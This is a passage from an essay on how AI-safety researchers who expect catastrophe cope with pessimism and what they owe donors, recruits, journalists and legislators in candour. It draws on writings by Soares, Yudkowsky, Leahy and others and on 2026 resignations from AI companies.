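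Soares called his stronger method *willful inconsistency*. He got himself to believe intuitively that a hostile AI would arrive in exactly fifteen years. When he thought about it explicitly, he expected it to take decades and thought other dangers might come first. He couldn't turn off the intuitive belief when he finished work.

He did this to make himself specialise. If one problem deserves 30% of the world's effort, it is more efficient for 30% of researchers to work on it full time than for every researcher to give it 30% of their week. But someone who feels that most of what matters lies elsewhere will be tempted to work on everything at once, and the false deadline stopped him from feeling that way.

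This is much closer to self-deception. He wrote that he was lying to his intuitions, and he expected them to guide him whenever he wasn't paying attention. He warned that the technique could cause guilt and intense stress, and didn't recommend it to others. It could also distort decisions he never meant it to affect. If the 3% researcher made herself feel that she had only two years left, she might drop a long-term theory that her own evidence favoured, or not save for her old age.

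Soares's case also shows that people can deceive themselves into pessimism. He made himself more frightened than he thought the evidence justified. The fifteen-year deadline he set in 2014 would fall in 2029, and Geoffrey Irving now thinks superintelligence could arrive by about then. But Soares chose the deadline for its effect on his work, and he would have set the same one if the danger had been a century away.

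Critics replied that a person who holds contradictory beliefs cannot reliably control which one she acts on. For example, someone who believes both that driving is dangerous and that she is perfectly safe whenever she drives may act on the second belief on a wet night, when she needs the first.

One critic had used such tricks herself. She had learned to believe that deadlines and flights were earlier than they were, and to forget the true times, so she was almost never late. She later turned against the practice because it weakened her habit of stopping to investigate whenever something didn't make sense, which she valued more. Someone who wants to keep beliefs she knows are false has to ignore some of those moments. Soares answered that many people he knew reasoned better than he did but were held back by a lack of motivation.

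Both could be right, but about different kinds of work. If the 3% researcher has to transcribe a thousand test results by Friday, a false belief about her own stamina will probably do little harm. But when she reads the results, she has to notice the one that doesn't fit, and a habit of ignoring unwelcome evidence could make her miss it.

Soares has since disowned the essay. In a note at the top, he says that people can get all the same benefits without compromising their beliefs, but he doesn't explain how. In an early reply, one reader had already suggested a way to do this for goals. The would-be rock star only has to concentrate on the music for a while and stop checking every hour whether it is making her famous. She doesn't have to convince herself that music is her final goal.

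### Changing neither

In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (December 2025), Yudkowsky explained how he copes with expecting the end of the world. He dislikes the cliché of a character driven mad by approaching doom, so he declines to play that part. He also reminds himself that the end of the world isn't about him, and he simply decides to stay sane.

The last method depends on what he calls the "epistemic-instrumental firewall", a strict separation between what is true and what it would be useful to believe. Someone violates it if her reason for predicting that she will stay calm is that the prediction will calm her. He objects to "hyperstition", or making something come true by believing it, for the same reason.

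His own method can look much the same from outside. On the rare mornings when he uses it to get out of bed, he does roughly this:

1. He notices that his mind holds an image of what he is about to do, which at the moment is staying in bed.
2. He replaces it with an image of himself getting up.
3. He lets the new image turn into movement a few seconds later.

The new image feels like a prediction, but he treats it as a plan because he uses it to control his body. He doesn't consult it when he estimates how often he gets up on time. Similarly, he refuses to rehearse falling apart when the news about AI gets worse, since he thinks people often do dramatic things because they expected to.

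Marušić would call the thought "I'll get up" a belief that doesn't have to follow the evidence, because getting up is up to the person. Yudkowsky says it isn't a belief. An advantage of Yudkowsky's view is that the ordinary rules of evidence can apply to every belief. If 40% of people leave AI safety within ten years, the 3% researcher can plan to stay and picture herself staying, but still put her chance of leaving at 40% when she decides how much money to save.

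Like Marušić's argument, the method applies only to a person's own conduct. Anyone who treats "we will survive" as a plan of this kind is again believing something because it is useful.

Yudkowsky acknowledges that a decision can't cure everything. He says that someone whose brain is short of a neurotransmitter may need medication, and that he knows no simple way to switch off suffering. His critics argue that avoiding a dramatic breakdown is easier than knowing what a sane person should do. Someone who has always found meaning in leaving a mark on the world may stay calm and still not know how to live when she expects nothing to last.

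One critic also worried about his contempt for the journalists who ask how he is coping. Some of them may be frightened themselves, and someone who dismisses the question as a cliché could miss a chance to explain the danger. A distaste for drama could also become a way of avoiding information, which can let a person deceive herself without breaking any rule about what to believe.

Other pessimists also leave their beliefs and goals alone, and work on tolerating their feelings. They borrow from acceptance and commitment therapy, in which "acceptance" means making room for an unpleasant feeling, not accepting a premise. They compare themselves to someone with a terminally ill relative, who doesn't pretend a cure is coming or avoid the subject, but lets the grief be there while enjoying a meal or playing with a child. On this approach, a person may try to feel better by correcting a mistaken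 belief or improving the situation, but not by adopting a comforting falsehood or refusing to think about the problem.

People who try this also feel tempted to become too pessimistic. Uncertainty is tiring, and bad news hurts less when a person has already given up hope. The researcher who gives success a 3% chance may find it easier to round her 97% chance of catastrophe up to 100%, but she would be deceiving herself just as much as if she had lowered it to 50%.

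### Judging advice from the people it helped

These writers mostly report what worked for them. Ladish is very confident that "dying with dignity" is the wrong frame for him, somewhat confident that "playing to your outs" suits people like him, and not very confident that it should replace Yudkowsky's phrase in general. He also reports that a leading alignment researcher lost some motivation after hearing Yudkowsky say repeatedly that every plan would fail, but he doesn't know how common this is. Yudkowsky expects that almost nobody can copy his methods, but the colleague who asked him to write them down says he himself had become less melodramatic with the help of similar reminders.

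Such reports are weak evidence, even when they are honest. Soares admitted that his productivity might have come from luck or his genes. People who tried one of these frames and then left the field are less likely to write about it. Oettingen and Mayer's findings about fantasies give some reason to be careful with Ladish's pleasant pictures of the future.

The 3% researcher could test a frame on herself using the note she made of her credence and reasons before she started. She would add her ranking of possible projects, then update the note after three months. If she has worked more and the note has changed only where she has new evidence, the frame is probably safe for her. If her 3% has become 15% and she can't say why, she should stop using the frame, even if she has been unusually productive.

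## What an honest advocate may say and must disclose

Other people rely on what the 3% researcher tells them, and they can't read the note she wrote to herself. Suppose a possible donor takes her to lunch. She can keep her 3% from him in several ways:

- She can lie: "I think we'll probably make it."
- She can mislead him with a truth, such as "Plenty of people in my field think we'll make it." They do, but he will assume that she agrees with them.
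- She can withhold it, by talking about her tests all through lunch and never mentioning humanity's odds.
- If he asks, she can decline to answer.

Lying is usually defined as saying something you believe is false and intending your listener to believe it, so only "I think we'll probably make it" is a lie. If an advocate chooses her words so that a listener will draw a false conclusion, it is a weak excuse that he drew it himself, though many people think this makes misleading someone less bad than lying to him.

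Some writers use these terms much more broadly. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, the researchers Huppert and Levine define people as dishonest whenever they communicate in a way that fosters false beliefs, which can include dodging a question. Leahy and Gabe applied a similar standard to AI safety in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), writing that people who hide their beliefs in ways that predictably mislead others are lying, whatever they intend. A follow-up post, *On lies and liars*, extends the word "lying" to accidents and to sincere people who repeat their group's mistakes.

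One commenter on *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* objected that the post presupposes a rule about how people should communicate and then calls every breach of it "lying". The broad definition is partly justified, since the donor ends up equally wrong whether the advocate lied to him or misled him. But it also treats declining to answer the same as misleading him, even though a donor who is refused an answer knows that he is missing something and can ask somebody else, while one who is misled has no reason to ask.

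### Asserting what one does not believe

Someone who asserts a claim presents it as true, and her listeners may assume she believes it. Philosophers call this the sincerity condition. It explains why "humanity will survive, but I don't believe it will" sounds absurd, even though both halves could be true. Some philosophers hold that people should assert only what they know. By that stricter standard, the 3% researcher could assert neither that humanity will survive nor that it won't, but she could still report her credence, because she knows roughly what it is.

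Barristers often assert things they don't believe, and they aren't generally considered liars. A barrister may tell the jury that her client was at home on the night of the robbery even if she privately doubts it, because the jury knows that she speaks for her client and that another barrister will argue the opposite. If the client confesses to her, English professional rules still let her argue that the prosecution hasn't proved its case, but she can no longer tell the jury that he was at home.

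A student debater argues for whichever side she was assigned. If she gave the same speech as a witness before the town council, the assignment wouldn't excuse her for arguing something she didn't believe, because the councillors would think she was telling them her opinion.

Philosophers are a harder case, because they assert controversial theories in their own names. Sanford Goldberg argues that philosophers disagree so widely and persistently that they often aren't justified in believing their own theories. He thinks they may still assert them, because everyone in the discussion knows how contested the subject is and expects less of an assertion. Zach Barnett proposes that a philosopher is sincere if she defends what seems right to her when she sets aside others' disagreement. He compares philosophers to a team solving logic puzzles. The team does best if each member submits the answer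 she reached by her own reasoning, even if she has stopped believing it because her teammates got different answers.

Alexandra Plakias defends publishing arguments for conclusions the author doesn't believe, since readers can judge an argument without knowing what its author thinks of it. Will Fleisher agrees that authors needn't believe the thesis they advocate, but he thinks they should believe the evidence they report, because readers have to take their word for it.

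Both Barnett's idea and Fleisher's limit apply to AI safety. Suppose a safety researcher's own analysis gives humanity a 15% chance, and he has lowered his estimate to 3% only because colleagues he respects are more pessimistic. At a workshop he can defend 15%, since the group will learn more if he doesn't copy the others. But a minister who asks for his estimate wants the one he would act on, which is 3%. He may also argue for a theory of alignment that he only half believes, but if he tells the workshop that his tests caught nine out of ten deceptive systems, that must be true.

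### Who knows that an advocate may not mean it

All these people can assert what they don't believe because their audiences know what they are doing. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* repeats a business executive's question about whether a lie is really a lie if everyone knows about it. His excuse works only if "everyone" includes the person he is talking to.

A safety team's confident talk in meetings can be a convention of this kind, but people outside the team may not know about it.

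Audiences differ in how well they can discount an advocate's optimism. An experienced grant-maker has read hundreds of applications and discounts their cheerfulness. *Deep Honesty* describes a very optimistic application that leaves out the applicant's own concerns as shallow honesty, in contrast to being upfront about the project's weaknesses. A retired engineer who makes his first donation after reading a book about AI doesn't know how much to discount, and a recruit straight from university knows even less about how people in the field talk. Legislators know that lobbyists say what suits their clients, but they invite a safety researcher as an expert and expect to hear what she thinks.

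The reaction to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 also suggests that the public doesn't know the field's habits. Olson, in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, remarks that people have known for years that Anthropic's leaders think AI could annihilate civilisation. Yet by her count nearly 150 million people viewed Coxon's post, and *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk in the following days. Some viewers probably just enjoyed the drama, but many seem to have been surprised by something insiders took for granted.

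Listeners can also discount a warning that the speaker has already softened. The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that some people dismiss talk of extinction as a corporate publicity stunt (openparliament.ca). He replied that these concerns are decades old and predate OpenAI and Anthropic. A legislator who believes it is a stunt will assume that researchers exaggerate the danger. If the 3% researcher softens her view to sound reasonable, he will discount it further and may conclude that she is hardly worried.

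### The 3% researcher's sentences

Very little of what she is tempted to say is plainly false, so she has to consider what each listener would conclude from it.

The researcher does no harm by saying "This work could matter" to a colleague who knows her odds. But other listeners expect her to be as informative as she can, as Paul Grice pointed out about conversation in general. If a surgeon says an operation could work, the patient won't guess that the chance is three in a hundred. So the researcher should also tell the graduate that she expects humanity to fail anyway.

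An advocate may believe that enough years remain to negotiate a treaty but that governments will waste them. If she says only that "there is still time", she misleads people, because they will think that time was the main problem. "There's still time for a treaty, but I don't expect governments to use it" is gloomier, but it also shows campaigners that they need to press governments to act.

"When we solve alignment" assumes success without asserting it, so a listener can easily accept the assumption without noticing. In a planning meeting, "When we solve alignment, who will check the solution?" is a good question, because everyone there knows that "when" marks a premise. On a recruitment page the phrase is misleading, and changing "when" to "if" would fix it.

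If an advocate who gives humanity about a 3% chance tells a donor, "Your grant will help make AI safe," she implies that AI will end up safe. He may discount this, just as few donors to cancer charities conclude from similar claims that a cure is close. But even if he halves whatever fundraisers promise, he will think humanity has a 50% chance. She could tell him instead that the grant will pay for two years of tests, which she thinks would slightly improve very poor odds. He may well still give, since what his money achieves depends on how much difference the tests make.

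An advocate who says "I would rather not give a number" is refusing openly, which misleads nobody by itself. But refusing selectively can mislead people. If she tells everyone that her tests have an 80% chance of working, but declines to give a number when they ask about humanity's chances, they may guess that she has no firm view, or a middling one.

Messinger and Critch's *The Onion Test for Personal and Institutional Honesty* suggests a way to check a refusal like this. It describes a person or organisation as having layers, like an onion, and allows each layer to hide what is inside as long as it doesn't mislead people about the kind of thing that is there. Someone who says she keeps her health private passes the test if she is hiding gout, but fails if she is hiding a cocaine business. By this test the 3% researcher can say, "I don't give out my number, but I'm much more pessimistic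 than most people who do this work."

A reviewer of the test doubted that such warnings are always enough. If a friend says only that she keeps her finances private, you might assume she is broke, keep paying for her dinner, and feel annoyed when you find out that she is rich. Similarly, if the researcher only declines to give her estimate, a hopeful graduate will assume it is a hopeful one. So the researcher also needs to say that she is pessimistic.

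In the last and worst sentence, she tells a newspaper that humanity has a 30% chance, because her real estimate, 3%, sounds like giving up. The change multiplies the odds by about fourteen. If talks between two rival governments would double the odds, a reader who trusts her judgement will react as if nearly four such pieces of good news had arrived, when none has. She might accept 25% as a premise to keep a good colleague on a project, but the newspaper's readers haven't agreed to any premise and think 30% is her forecast, so she is lying to them. She could truthfully be less precise and say "well under 10%" or "somewhere between 1% and 11%, depending on which picture of AI is right".

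### Reasons to keep quiet

Hearing low odds of success can do harm. Kant's argument about discouragement applies to the people she talks to as well as to her, and Ladish reported that one researcher lost motivation this way. But this is mostly a reason to be careful about when she shares her odds. Colleagues who already know them don't need to hear them repeatedly. If her eight-year-old niece asks whether everyone is going to die, she can say only that lots of clever people are working on it. *On lies and liars* is strict about lying, but it defends even lying to people who pry into one's private life.

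How she feels about her 3% is private in that sense. She may not want to tell a journalist whether she cries about it or has decided against having children. The 3% itself is harder to call private once people are paying for her advice about AI.

Her number is also unreliable, and once she publishes it, she can't control how others use it. In 2023 a campaign called Control AI hired a truck to drive around Parliament Square in London, playing a video of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano giving a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover and an overall 50% chance of doom. The back of the truck carried a slogan against "responsible scaling", a policy under which companies keep building more powerful AI but promise to add safeguards or stop if their tests turn up certain dangers. Christiano had helped to develop the idea. Eric Neyman, who worked for him, thought the truck was an attack on him, while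 another commenter thought it was more like an ordinary news clip. The quotations seem to have been accurate, but anyone watching could easily have thought that Christiano agreed with the slogan.

Advocates also worry that nobody will listen to them. Leahy and Gabe set out the reasoning, which they say they had heard from too many people:

1. It would be great if progress towards human-level AI stopped, but that isn't feasible.
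2. So I will advocate something feasible, even if it isn't ideal.
3. If I admit to an extreme belief, people will take me less seriously about the feasible thing.
4. So I will be tactical in what I say, while avoiding outright lies.

The reasoning isn't foolish, and step 3 is probably true of some audiences. The problem is step 4, because being tactical can mean either leaving the extreme belief out or leading people to think one doesn't hold it. A campaigner who says "I'm here today to talk about testing rules" is leaving it out. She is misleading people if she calls those rules the sensible middle ground while privately thinking they are nearly useless.

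People can also easily suspect concealment where there isn't any. Leahy and Gabe accused Christiano of "the loudest silence". He replied that he didn't think he had ever hidden his views, and that he often said the risk would be lower if everyone could agree to build AI later and more slowly. He usually added that this seemed costly and politically difficult. Another commenter pointed out that people may avoid saying "we should stop" because they don't know which kind of stop would help. For example, pausing the largest training runs while chips keep improving might only lead to a sudden jump later. Neyman thought the accusation of bad faith was itself harmful, because two people can't work out who is right if one treats everything the other says as a calculated move.

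### Reasons for candour

MIRI says candour is generally a good default, and it has been candid even when that was awkward. In its 2024 announcement, it admitted that its new policy work would probably fail and included a footnote in which a colleague argued for keeping the focus on research. The public had also taken its blunt warnings better than MIRI expected. This is some evidence that candour can work, but it doesn't show that quieter organisations would have done better by copying MIRI. Officials may have listened to those organisations partly because MIRI made them look moderate.

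*Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues against campaigning on job losses, bioterrorism or data centres' water use while privately worrying about extinction. It calls this dishonest and warns that people are good at spotting dishonesty. The second claim is doubtful as a general rule, since psychologists have mostly found that people who judge from a speaker's manner detect lies little better than chance. But journalists and officials have years to compare what a campaigner tells different people, and a single contradiction is enough to expose her.

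A better argument against the tactic is that it produces the wrong laws. Eli Tyre, replying to Leahy and Gabe, described people who argue for regulating advanced AI because it could help someone make a biological weapon. He thought most of them were sincerely worried about that but left out other worries that would make them sound too strange. He based this on conversations with people in or near policy work and admitted that he was far from the action. Suppose one such campaigner convinced a senator. The senator might sensibly require screening of synthetic DNA orders and leave AI companies alone. That law would do nothing about the danger the campaigner fears most, even though everything she said was true.

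Bensinger defended candour on different grounds in 2022, after a reader complained that Yudkowsky's pessimism had caused confusion and concern. He replied that a high p(doom) and a low one are both just claims about the world, so people should scrutinise both equally. He was wary of any norm that would make people censor themselves more when their views were alarming.

A one-sided norm would distort public debate even if nobody said anything false. If five experts put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and five put it at 90%, their average is 47.5%. If four of the pessimists keep quiet to avoid causing alarm, a journalist who averages the other six gets about 19%. The bias can also run the other way, because journalists like frightening quotations and may never call an expert who says 5%. Bensinger's rule counts equally against both biases. It would also require the 3% researcher to let people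 question her estimate as hard as they would question somebody else's 97%.

Silence can also make people think they are alone. Leahy and Gabe told advocates who felt trapped by public views of what is respectable that they themselves help shape those views. When enough people speak together, each looks less eccentric. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, mentions a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. A single engineer making the same request would have taken a bigger risk.

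The researcher wants the donor's money and the graduate's help, so she is badly placed to judge case by case when a little false hope would be good for them. *Moral Judgments of Unconditional Honesty* (2023) reports, from five main experiments, that people generally think some kind lies are ethical. They still admire someone who tells the truth without first finding out how it will affect others, because they care more about preventing harmful lies than about allowing kind ones. Although the experiments show only what people approve of, the reasoning fits her case. If she never gives anyone better odds than she believes, she will occasionally depress somebody for no benefit, but she won't talk anybody into giving up medical school under a false impression.

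### Staying at an AI company, and leaving

*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that several safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic left within about a week of each other in February 2026 and announced it publicly. Coxon's departure in September drew far more attention, though he hadn't been a safety researcher. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data.

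He wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The word "could" is as vague here as in "this work could matter", since someone who puts the chance at 1% can say it as honestly as someone who puts it at 90%. Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, put the chance at over 10%, so readers could at least tell what one person meant.

Coxon also claimed that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing" in the press and express fear in private, according to LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026). If so, they are doing what Leahy and Gabe complained about. But he named nobody in that post, so readers can't use it to work out what any particular executive thinks. Someone who speaks carefully in public may be hiding fear for tactical reasons, or may be calm and simply careful.

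Both men qualified their warnings. Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'* reported that Hubinger thought the risk from present models was low and that his worry was superintelligence. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, Coxon told CNN that there was no risk of extinction at the moment because current models aren't intelligent enough to outsmart people on that scale. He had accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. In a later interview, reported in Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*, he said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but feared what the pressure of the race would make it do.

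None of these qualifications contradicts the original posts. But far more people will have seen a thread with well over 100 million views than read a follow-up interview, so a qualification that would change many readers' minds belongs in the thread. This standard is demanding, since posts are short and someone may be upset on the day he resigns. It also applies to optimists. A company misleads many people if it announces "our new model is our safest yet" on its front page and puts the alarming test results on page 140 of a technical report, even though it has hidden very little.

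Advocates should also disclose whatever might bias them. Coxon said he had been at Anthropic for only four months and had left before any of his equity there vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising its valuation. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, supported much of what Coxon said and noted that he was writing in a personal capacity. In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced that he was joining the company. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) said that he had shown the post to communications staff at both his old and new employers before publishing it, and that he spoke only for himself. Because he disclosed this, readers can decide how much weight to give it.

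Whether someone resigns or stays doesn't prove whether he expects doom, though people are quick to treat it as proof. Two colleagues may both put the chance of extinction at 10%, yet one leaves because he can't bear to take part, while the other stays because she thinks her replacement would be less careful. Marks said that companies keep building partly because of commercial pressure and partly because they fear less responsible rivals. Olson considers this sort of reasoning circular, and she may be right, but people can follow bad reasoning whatever they think the odds of extinction are. The only good way to learn someone's estimate is to ask, and they may decline to answer.

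An employee can be candid without giving odds of catastrophe. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and argued in *The Atlantic* that AI companies should operate like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). People can judge that proposal by looking at how nuclear plants work, without knowing how frightened he is.

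Candour inside a company can be risky. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the company said they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it hadn't fired them for raising safety concerns. The researchers disputed this and said they had never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Outsiders can't easily settle who is right. An employer can reasonably ask its staff to keep a new model's design secret, but it has a much weaker claim to secrecy about whether they think the model will kill people. Even so, an employee who has watched colleagues lose their jobs over sensitive information may keep quiet about the danger too.

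In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin wants more staff to object loudly from inside and sometimes to quit and speak out. He argues that companies listen because they fear losing people they can't easily replace. If the 3% researcher worked for an AI company, she would have to say so whenever she praised it, and she would have to be able to criticise it too. If her contract or her nerves stopped her from criticising it, her praise would be worth very little, and she ought to leave it out.

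### What a donor, a recruit and a minister need to know

How much an honest advocate must disclose depends on whom she is talking to. If a stranger on a train asks what she does for a living, she only has to make sure that whatever she chooses to say is true. The more someone risks by relying on her answer, and the less able he is to check it elsewhere, the more she has to volunteer.

The donor is risking money he can presumably spare, and he can ask other experts. He needs to know what his grant will buy, how much she thinks it will help, and that she considers the overall odds poor, but he doesn't need her estimate to the nearest percentage point. If he asks for it and she refuses, he can give his money to someone else.

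The graduate is risking his career, and the medical school may not hold his place. He is also unlikely to ask whether she expects to fail, because she is so enthusiastic. So she should tell him before he gives up the place. She should also explain that her figure of one in ten million for her own contribution is mostly guesswork, that his could be larger, smaller or even harmful, and that people on the team often sound more confident than they feel.

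She may be afraid that he will become a doctor instead, but she can't predict how hearing her 3% estimate would affect his decision. If he believes it, he may decide that a medical career would probably end early and that he would rather spend those years trying to prevent the catastrophe. Or he may decide to treat patients while there are still patients to treat. Either choice is reasonable. But if he joins because he thinks she expects to win, he hasn't really made that choice, and he may feel tricked and leave when he learns what she thinks.

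It can be hard to tell whether an expert has been candid with legislators, who stake other people's interests as well as their own. At a US Senate hearing, for example, Senator Peters asked about "apocalyptic" risks from AI. Two witnesses more or less said they didn't think this needed attention. Another, Jason Matheny, who ran the think tank RAND, replied, "I don't know."

Tyre had said he would count it as a lie if someone asked directly by a legislator implied a lower risk than she privately believed in. One commenter offered Matheny's answer as an example that seemed to count as a lie by this standard, partly to show that the standard was too strict. Tyre wasn't sure, because he thought Matheny might have been describing what anyone can know about the subject rather than giving his own best guess. Arthur Conmy watched the recording and pointed out that the senator had finished by asking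 how fast AI was advancing, so Matheny could have been uncertain about timing. After more discussion, Conmy mostly came to think that Matheny had chosen not to discuss the risk. Another commenter called this hiding, which he distinguished from lying.

None of Matheny's accusers knew what he believed, so the accusation rests on a guess about his private opinion. "I don't know" can also be sincere. The 3% researcher doesn't *know* whether humanity will survive either, but if she said only that, the senator would wrongly think she had no view. Tyre drafted a better reply, in which the witness says that such forecasting is very difficult and that he can't speak with confidence, but that his best guess after years of reading is that the catastrophic concerns are credible. That reply takes perhaps fifteen seconds and gives the senator roughly the right idea without a number.

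The minister who asks the 3% researcher whether her measure will work needs to hear more than "it can be done", because he has to decide what to do. Suppose the measure is a treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence. For governments that aren't ready to go so far, MIRI proposes a fallback called an "off switch", meaning the legal powers and technical means to shut down a dangerous project if they later decide they must. If the treaty has a 90% chance of holding, the minister might delay preparing an off switch. If it has a 6% chance, he will very likely need one. If she tells him only that the treaty can be done, he may agree to it without preparing the fallback.

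"Probably not, but I know of nothing better" is true, but he can't tell from it whether she thinks the alternatives are slightly worse or hopeless. She could say that she gives the treaty about one chance in sixteen and any other measure less than one in a hundred, and that he should prepare the off switch as well. He may still drop the treaty, but he will have rejected what she actually thinks, and he will have some reason to believe her when she comes back next year to say that something has changed.
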